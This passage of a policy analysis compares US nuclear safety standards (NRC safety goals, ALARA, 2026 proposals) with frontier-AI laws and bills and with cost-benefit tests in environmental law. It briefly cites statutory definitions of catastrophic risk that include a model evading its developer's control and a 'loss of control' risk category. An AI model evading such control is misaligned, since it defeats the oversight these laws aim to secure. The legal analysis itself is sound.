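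Both figures appear in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC drafted in 1997 for owners who want to use PRA to justify a change to a licensed plant. The guide divides proposed changes into bands according to how much they would increase risk:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | How the staff treat the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | They will normally consider it, whatever the plant's total risk |
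| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | They will consider it if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency is below 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | They will not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test its generators less often, and expects the chance that both fail to rise from 1% to 1.1%. Core damage frequency would rise by 5 in a million, and large early release frequency by 5 in 10 million. Both increases fall in the middle band, and if the power failures were the plant's only source of risk, both totals would stay under the guidelines. The staff would consider the request, but these numbers would not entitle the owner to approval, because the staff would also ask whether the change weakened defence in depth or used up too much safety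 margin.

### Why the goals do not define adequate protection

In June 1990 the NRC refused to declare that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the safety goals. It called adequate protection "a case by case finding" about a particular plant at a particular site, made in light of the whole body of regulations. The safety goals were for judging the regulations in general, not for making licensing decisions. The advisory committee had recommended much the same division. Under this approach, if plants built under the rules met the goals as a group, the rules were good enough to support the presumption of compliance.

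The Commission's main reason was that it thought PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, even though the plants it had sampled did better than the health objectives. The invented plant's core damage frequency, for example, is either half or one and a half times the guideline, depending on which estimate is used for the steam pump. If 1 in 10,000 were the legal minimum, the higher result would require the NRC to order improvements at any cost or close the plant. Hearings would turn into arguments about pump failure rates. The Commission had foreseen something like this in 1983, when it barred people from litigating the goals during their trial period.

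A plant could also miss a goal and still provide adequate protection, because the Commission did not intend the goals to mark the point at which a plant becomes unsafe. It set the figure at 0.1% of the background risk, low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and wrote in 1986 that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

In practice, the NRC uses the safety goals mainly above the legal minimum, to help decide whether a backfit would increase safety substantially. Under the agency's guidelines, for example, a backfit that cuts core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly meets that test.

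These are good reasons for not licensing plants on a calculated number alone, but less convincing ones for never saying roughly how much risk adequate protection allows. The Commission could say so while admitting that its estimates are uncertain, and it has since moved some way in that direction. In 2020 it told its staff that its policy on the safety goals, together with its expectations for safety performance, provides "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". Yet when the staff endorsed a chart of accident frequencies and doses for new designs the following month, they cautioned that the chart did not show regulatory limits.

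### Complaints of excess caution

Plant owners had a different complaint, that undefined standards meant the NRC's staff could always ask for more. In a 1981 survey, operators said the stream of new orders and reporting duties after Three Mile Island distracted them from running their plants safely. The following year, social scientists hired by the NRC found that its staff judged plants subjectively.

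In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study from the consulting firm Towers Perrin. It concluded that the NRC's official rules kept plants safe, but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The utilities had an interest in the study's conclusions, but the NRC's own inspector general supported part of it in 1995, finding that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

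Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. In 1997 the General Accounting Office faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants and failing to make owners correct safety problems. Both complaints could be right, because subjective judgement can produce too much caution at one plant and too little at another.

The NRC responded by relying more on PRA and on measured performance. In 1995 it formally encouraged the use of PRA. In 1997 the inspector general asked why the agency's earlier efforts to regulate by risk and performance had neither cut costs nor improved safety. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new system for overseeing reactors, which Longstreth and colleagues describe as its first comprehensive approach based on risk and performance.

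### Executive Order 14300 and the new accident thresholds

The current push for numbers comes from the White House. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to revise all its regulations. Section 5(h) calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Section 5(b) tells the agency to reconsider the ALARA principle for radiation and consider fixed limits instead. On 1 July 2026 the NRC issued proposals on both matters.

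The licensing proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the regulations. An NRC draft guide would supply the thresholds for sorting possible accidents into these categories. The category would determine which equipment has to meet the strictest requirements. The owner would still have to address an accident beyond the design basis, but could use ordinary equipment and more realistic assumptions.

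Suppose, for illustration, that the dividing line were 1 in 10,000 per year. If an analyst estimated the frequency of a severe flood at 1 in 8,000, the plant would need specially qualified equipment to survive it. At 1 in 12,000 it might not, although few flood records are long enough to distinguish the two frequencies. A fixed line makes the consequence of an estimate predictable but doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and the rarest events usually have the least data.

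The NRC argues that the existing categories were developed around large water-cooled reactors and give designers of other types little guidance on which equipment needs special treatment. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that applicants could justify a different approach without asking for an exemption. Another part of the proposal would let owners use core damage and large early release frequencies to show that a change is minor enough to make without the NRC's prior approval. The agency says this would supplement the deterministic basis of a plant's licence, not replace it.

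The thresholds would therefore be less decisive than the order's wording suggests. They would be used to classify accidents, but the NRC would still have to find reasonable assurance of adequate protection before licensing a plant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, told the NRC in a public comment posted by McGuire that enough guardrails must remain to achieve adequate protection.

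### Replacing ALARA with dose limits

The radiation proposal has caused more public argument. A worker at a nuclear plant may normally receive no more than 5 rem a year. Under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the employer must also pay for extra shielding or shorter shifts if the lower dose is worth the money.

The NRC says that owners commonly spend far more than its $5,200 per person-rem to reduce doses, and that how much more varies widely between companies. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, objects that ALARA is open-ended, and the agency also complains that inspectors can enforce it selectively. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the agency considered merely clarifying that only "reasonable" measures are necessary, but thought this would not solve the problem.

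The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions increase with the expected dose. According to the American Institute of Physics, employers would, for example, have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and take further steps at higher doses. They would no longer have to look for ways to reduce doses already below the limit.

Part of the dispute is scientific. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The evidence for this is fairly good at high doses. At very low doses, any extra cancers are hard to detect because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. The NRC now emphasises this uncertainty, but it knew about it in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon the model and ALARA. It said then that ALARA required only reasonable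 efforts, and it says in its new proposal that this is still true. The agency's case for change rests mainly on how people have applied ALARA and on the President's order, and much less on new evidence about radiation.

Critics expect people to receive more radiation. Pappas (2026) warns that this could include people living near nuclear facilities (*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the government of putting the wishes of the President and of companies that stand to profit ahead of scientific evidence. Nieh replies that the agency is not lowering its standards. "We're just removing the ambiguity", he told reporters (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

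Nieh is right that the main dose limits would stay the same, but that does not answer the critics, because ALARA exists to keep doses well below the limits. Removing it could raise actual doses without changing any limit. The proposal would also let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a cap over several years, and let the NRC allow exceptions to the public limits case by case. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that the dose limits for radioactive material released from plants would rise.

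How much doses would rise is uncertain, because existing plants could keep their current radiation programmes and many probably would. The NRC estimates savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that excessive caution about radiation has sometimes come at "great economic costs".

Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December 2026. Comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA From Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The American Society for Nondestructive Testing reported that the rule could take effect in early 2027. Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably review a final licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA.

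## The safety tests in current AI laws and bills

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, and Congress is considering federal ones. Most of this legislation regulates how companies plan, document and disclose their safety work. Only a few proposals would require a model or its safeguards to meet a certain level of safety, and they define that level in very different ways.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

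Nearly all these texts start from the same definition, which California enacted in September 2025. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

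- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could already find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds cyber weapons to the first item and replaces the test of whether the model's help was expert-level with a test of whether it was publicly available.

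This definition gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood. Officials might disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a man-made epidemic is material or negligible, and the text doesn't settle the question. The single-incident requirement also excludes some large harms. If a model helped 40 unconnected criminals poison ten people each, 400 people would be hurt, but no incident would come near the threshold.

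In the state laws, the definition determines which dangers a company has to write about. None of the three prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main duty in all three states falls on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. The subjects include safeguards, outside evaluators, computer security, the company's own use of its models,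 and the capability thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous.

The company chooses those thresholds. It must also describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model. That phrase resembles the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, but the company judges what is adequate, and the law does not require its review to reach any particular result. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model that could guide a novice through most of the work of making a nerve agent, provided a vice-president approved, the company would satisfy the duty by publishing that policy honestly and following it.

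The developer could also change the policy. When it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law sets no standard for what would justify a weaker framework. A reactor owner, by contrast, has to obey the NRC's rules until the agency changes them.

The duty to comply still has some force. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include a company's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that promised to test every model for biological weapons risk and then skipped the test to meet a launch date could have to pay. However, precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because critics and customers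 can compare frameworks and embarrass a company whose framework is empty.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This is the closest they come to a rule about how confident a company must be that its model is safe. A company needs a reasonable basis for calling its model safe, but it doesn't need that basis to release the model.

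The California and New York legislatures both wrote in their statements of findings and intent that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Neither repeated this standard of conduct among the duties. California's legislature also wrote in its findings that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

New York originally went further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes the version enacted in December 2025 as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. A later amendment repealed the article containing that prohibition and replaced it with duties close to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

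The final New York law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contact people, not the safety of the model.

The Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 goes significantly further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In the version that the state senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in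 each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The auditor reports whether the company "has substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, but does not have to decide whether the company's tests were any good or its safeguards strong enough. In the nerve agent example, the auditor would check that the vice-president had signed.

### The balancing test in the FRONTIER Act

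Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee with three sponsors from each party. It developed from Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. Trahan proposed revisions in November 2026, but the provisions described here are those of the bill as introduced.

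The bill would require "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this standard the benchmark that auditors would use.

The definition creates a balancing test, even though it contains the word "adequate". Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $300 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. Now suppose a competitor's product already provides most of those benefits, and the model would add only $100 billion. The model then fails until its developer reduces the chance of catastrophe below 0.5%. The danger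 to the public is the same in both cases, and under the Atomic Energy Act the regulator would have considered only that danger.

The test also doesn't require developers to take cheap precautions once the total benefits exceed the total risk. If a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe in the first case, the developer could leave it out and still pass. The NRC's cost test for backfits instead compares the cost of an additional precaution with the safety it would add.

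These calculations assume that an auditor multiplies probability by harm, but the bill doesn't prescribe a method. It also doesn't specify how to value a life, whose benefits count, or whether the developer's profits are included. Any anticipated benefit can count in the model's favour, however small or widely spread, but a harm counts against it only if it fits the definition of catastrophic risk, which a thousand separate frauds would not.

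The test would apply to very few companies, because a developer would have to be "very large", with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A company that had spent $9 billion would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor to check its compliance, much as in Illinois, but nobody would have to judge whether its safeguards met the benchmark.

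A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. The Under Secretary could use them to set a stricter standard by specifying which capabilities require which safeguards. But the sponsors' summary describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill specifies only that the rules must address the listed contents of a framework, which include the thresholds the developer itself uses.

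### What the auditors could do

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. Applicants would submit a plan setting out their tests, their methods, their procedure for prescribing corrections, and how they would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that models reached the acceptable level.

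Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would approve the auditor's method, and the auditor would then judge the developer. No official would ordinarily have to decide whether a given model was safe enough. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, the NRC makes the safety finding on the plant itself.

At least every six months, the auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, identifying any failure to reach the acceptable level and recommending the corrective actions needed. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. Within another seven days, the auditor would give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have to report this within seven days.

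The bill is less clear about what happens if the developer refuses to make the corrections. It lists the provisions whose violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, missing a response or publication deadline, or misrepresenting the facts. The list does not include falling short of the acceptable level or ignoring a recommendation. A developer could apparently reply on time that it planned to change nothing, receive the auditor's opinion that this was inadequate, send the opinion to the government, and keep its model on the market.

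The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation, because the rules on auditors must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could be read as a power to make developers act. The phrase more naturally refers to corrections by auditors, though, since it appears among the rules for licensing them and only auditors hold licences under the bill.

The auditor would have more to lose, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The only exception would be if the auditor had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer had ignored them. This would give auditors a strong reason to report doubts, but also a reason to recommend more than is necessary, since excess caution would not lose them their licence, though it might lose them customers.

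None of this has to happen before a release. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model no later than the day it deployed the model, and the next audit might come months afterwards. The audit also has no formal burden of proof. The developer must open its records and systems, and the auditor forms a professional judgement, but the bill does not specify how confident the auditor must be or what happens if the evidence is too thin to support a judgement. A reactor applicant would fail in that case, but it is unclear whether a developer would.

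### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk in a model that failed the benchmark would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The finding concerns only danger, so the model's benefits are not considered at this stage. This makes Section 8 a little closer to adequate protection than the audit is. But the NRC must act when adequate protection requires it, whereas the Secretary "may" issue an order and would be free to decline because the model was popular or a foreign competitor was catching up.

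The danger needed to justify an order depends on the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a risk of future harm. Under a literal reading, then, a model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a disaster in five years poses a "present" risk today, and the Secretary could act immediately. But the section's heading refers to emergencies, which suggests that the disaster itself must be close. If a court adopted this narrower reading, the Secretary could not use section 8 against a model that clearly failed the benefit test but posed no near-term threat.

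The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to replace it with a final order.
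4. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

At the hearing, the Secretary "shall bear the burden" of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define adequate evidence. The burden is also easier to meet than it sounds because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, conducts the hearing. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

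Because the Secretary bears the burden of proof, inconclusive test results would favour the developer. The time limits also favour the developer, because an order ends unless the Secretary keeps renewing it. If officials are distracted, short of staff or undecided, the developer can resume.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would also bar states from requiring their own approval before a model's release. It does not clearly cover a plain ban on releasing models above some level of danger, like the one New York repealed, though a developer would surely argue that it did.

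### A duty of care or a court order

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two Senate aides said the bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text by mid-September.

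A duty of care regulates conduct, so a company that tries conscientiously to prevent a catastrophe may meet its duty even if its model could still cause one. In ordinary American negligence law, the duty often depends on cost too. Under a formula from a 1947 case, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a filter costs $2 million a year and would remove a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected saving is $1 million a year, so the formula wouldn't require the filter. Congress could write a stricter duty for AI, but unless it did so explicitly, courts would probably borrow from negligence law.

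The power to block unsafe models may be closer to nuclear law, depending on what "unsafe" means and whether the company needs permission first. If the government must find a model unsafe before it can act, the power resembles section 103(d) of the Atomic Energy Act, which bars a licence only when the agency concludes that granting it would do harm.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The House bill lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later before a deferential judge, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge that the danger exists. This better protects developers from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but the requirement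 is hardest to meet for a new kind of model, because there is little evidence to show a court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, without a safety statute in place, the federal government used export controls to restrict a model that its developer had already released. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, and officials impose them for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Export law has no test for whether a model is safe enough for the public.

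This is almost the reverse of nuclear licensing on the four questions. There is no required level of safety, so developers have nothing to prove, officials have no stated degree of confidence to reach, and a developer whose model is restricted cannot show that it passes a legal test. Officials may consider much besides safety, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider the effect on the American economy. The act also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action.

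Such interventions may have become common. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on "unspecified criteria". ARI wants a new law and has an interest in making the present situation look arbitrary, but a government that restricts models without a statutory test has little basis for showing that its decisions aren't arbitrary.

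The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by other means would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause might not have prevented the June restriction, because it covers only actions based wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk. Officials could say they acted to keep a technology from foreign rivals, and a court would then have to determine their real reason.

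### Adequacy standards that may not fall

ARI's own proposal is for the federal government to set minimum safety standards that "define adequacy" and to hold every covered developer's framework to them. It would cover any company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, a much lower bar than the FRONTIER Act sets for its audits. Frameworks would have to deal with five kinds of risk:

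- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- loss of control over a model.

For each, the developer would state how it tests the model, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would require it to respond. The framework would also have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment.

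Two kinds of examination would follow. Compliance assurance checks whether the developer does what its framework promises, as the Illinois audit does. Adequacy assurance checks whether the framework itself meets the federal standards. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with compliance assurance, but would never let the government delegate the judgement of adequacy. It also opposes giving auditors immunity from lawsuits once the public depends on their work. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed auditors immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct.

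ARI also proposes that if people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until the disagreement is resolved. In practice, this puts much of the burden of proof on the developer, who can't proceed while doubts remain. For dangers that the standards fail to anticipate, officials could issue an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, so the burden of proof would then fall on the government.

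The standards could rise but not fall. ARI allows the regulator to relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety is never lower than in the previous cycle. This rule is meant to stop companies from weakening their commitments when competition intensifies, which the state laws allow them to do. Nuclear law has no such rule, and the NRC may drop precautions that go beyond adequate protection.

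A rule against lowering the margin is also hard to apply when nobody can measure it. Suppose the first standards require developers to keep a class of models off the internet, and two years later better monitoring seems to make this unnecessary. The regulator would have to show that the public is at least as safe under monitoring, but it would have no common unit for comparing the two. It might keep the old requirement for lack of proof, or declare the margins equal because it wanted to drop the requirement. It might also set the first standards too low, knowing that strict ones would be hard to undo.

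The blueprint is less clear about what the standards may take into account. ARI writes that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand more than any company has yet achieved, as the NRC can. But the blueprint doesn't bar the regulator from considering cost, and companies could use the word "informs" to argue that a safeguard is too expensive to be feasible.

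### How close each comes to adequate protection

The table puts the four questions to each text, with the Atomic Energy Act for comparison.

| Text | How safe must it be? | How sure must the judge of safety be? | Who must prove it? | What else may count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Adequate protection | Reasonable assurance | The applicant, before the reactor runs | Neither cost nor benefits |
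| California, New York and Illinois | No required level | Not specified | The state, if it alleges a violation | Whatever the developer chooses |
| FRONTIER Act, audits | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Auditor's professional judgement | No formal burden | Anticipated benefits |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | No imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" of danger | The Secretary of Commerce | Not in the finding, but the Secretary may decline to act |
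| Senate talks | Models must not be "unsafe", still undefined | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | No imminent catastrophic risk | Enough to persuade a court | The government | None reported |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal minimum standards that may not fall | Government examination | The developer in a dispute over safeguards, the government in an emergency | Feasibility |
| Export controls | No required level | Not specified | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | National security, foreign policy and the economy |

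ARI's blueprint comes closest to the Atomic Energy Act. Like the Act, it would have Congress require adequacy and a public regulator decide what adequacy means, and it would not let a model's usefulness excuse a failure to meet the standards. The main difference is that the NRC makes a finding about a particular plant, whereas ARI's regulator would make one about a company's framework and test models against it. A good framework may still not suit an unusual model. The blueprint also does not say that a developer must wait for a favourable finding before each release, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

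Like adequate protection, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act considers only danger, but it reverses the burden of proof and applies only in an emergency. Anthropic's draft does the same but gives the government less power. The FRONTIER Act's audits would cover the largest developers continuously, well before an emergency, but a dangerous model could meet the audits' benchmark by being useful enough.

The state laws are the furthest from an adequate protection standard, though they are the only ones in force or about to be. They could still supply part of what a stricter law would need, since a regulator judging adequacy would have to start from the tests, thresholds and incident reports these laws require from companies. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

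All of these laws and proposals differ from the Atomic Energy Act in what happens if the government does nothing. The Act bars a reactor from running without a finding of adequate protection, whereas the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let a frontier model go on sale unless an official acts to stop it. ARI's blueprint would do the same, except where someone has disputed a safeguard or the developer's own framework requires the developer to stop.

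## Whether costs and benefits should count in a safety test for AI

Under the audits in the FRONTIER Act, a model's benefits could justify its risks, whereas the NRC may not weigh benefits or cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Congress has faced the same choice in laws on air pollution, toxic substances in the workplace, industrial chemicals and pesticides. Under most of these laws, officials ignore cost when they decide how much danger is too much, but may consider it when they decide what to do about the danger. The laws differ most in whether officials may leave people exposed to a risk they have already found too great because reducing it would cost too much.

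| Danger | Words of the legal test | Where cost can count | Can cost leave people exposed to a risk found too great? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common air pollutants | "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety" | How and when polluters cut emissions | For a time, through later deadlines |
| Hazardous air pollutants, under the law as it stood in 1987 | "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health" | The size of the extra margin | No, apart from short waivers and a national security exemption |
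| Toxic substances at work | "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and protective "to the extent feasible" | How far employers must reduce the risk | Yes |
| Industrial chemicals since 2016 | "unreasonable risk", judged "without consideration of costs" | The choice among restrictions, and exemptions | Yes, through temporary exemptions for critical uses |
| Pesticide residues in food | "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" | Narrow exceptions | Within fixed limits, for example to avoid disrupting the food supply |

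### Clean air

In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ozone and particles in outdoor air. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states challenged the new limits, partly because the EPA had not considered what they would cost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the EPA must set each limit without considering cost, by finding the highest concentration of the pollutant that public health can tolerate and lowering it to provide a margin of safety.

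The businesses argued that a very strict limit could close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty would damage people's health. Scalia called this "unquestionably true", but he thought Congress had known it in 1970 and had dealt with it in other parts of the Clean Air Act. One section, for instance, let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. States could also consider cost when choosing which polluters had to cut emissions.

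Ignoring cost did not require the EPA to eliminate all risk. Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary, so a limit stricter than protecting public health required would also break the law. He added that proof the EPA was secretly considering cost would be a reason to strike down its limits.

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) is closer to the nuclear scheme. It concerned vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics, with no known safe dose. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted zero emissions. The EPA had required the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. The agency's lawyer told the court that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower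 would cost far too much.

Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full court, rejected both positions. The EPA first had to decide what level of emissions was safe, based only on the risk to health. It could then consider cost and feasibility in deciding how far below that level to set the limit. That year, the same court found much the same two tiers in the Atomic Energy Act.

The EPA had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused at most 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near them, so its limits would have left about one a year. Bork objected that the agency had never said whether one a year was acceptable. He did not hold that it was too many. A law that required AI developers to use the best available safeguards would also fail to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the best safeguards for a very dangerous model might not be good enough.

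### Work, chemicals and food

The Benzene case of 1980 shows how much can depend on the finding of danger. Judges often cite it for the point that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical was safe and asked only how low employers could afford to go. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, said that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes was.

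An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about 1 death per 2,000 workers, not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA had refused to rely on the estimate and had made no finding of its own. The lower limit did not take effect until 1987, after OSHA had done the analysis.

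Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required it to show that the benefits were reasonably related to the cost. A year later, in a case about cotton dust in textile mills, the Court declined to read "feasible" as requiring that comparison. Employers therefore have to take precautions they can afford, even if an economist would call them poor value, but not ones they cannot afford, so their workers may continue to face a significant risk.

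The law on industrial chemicals used to let cost count in deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not properly compared the costs and benefits of milder measures. In 2016 Congress told the EPA to judge risk without considering cost, though the agency must still consider cost when choosing among restrictions. In 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States. The old test does not fully explain the 33 years between the ruling and that ban, since the EPA could have tried again sooner but was reluctant to go through another such fight.

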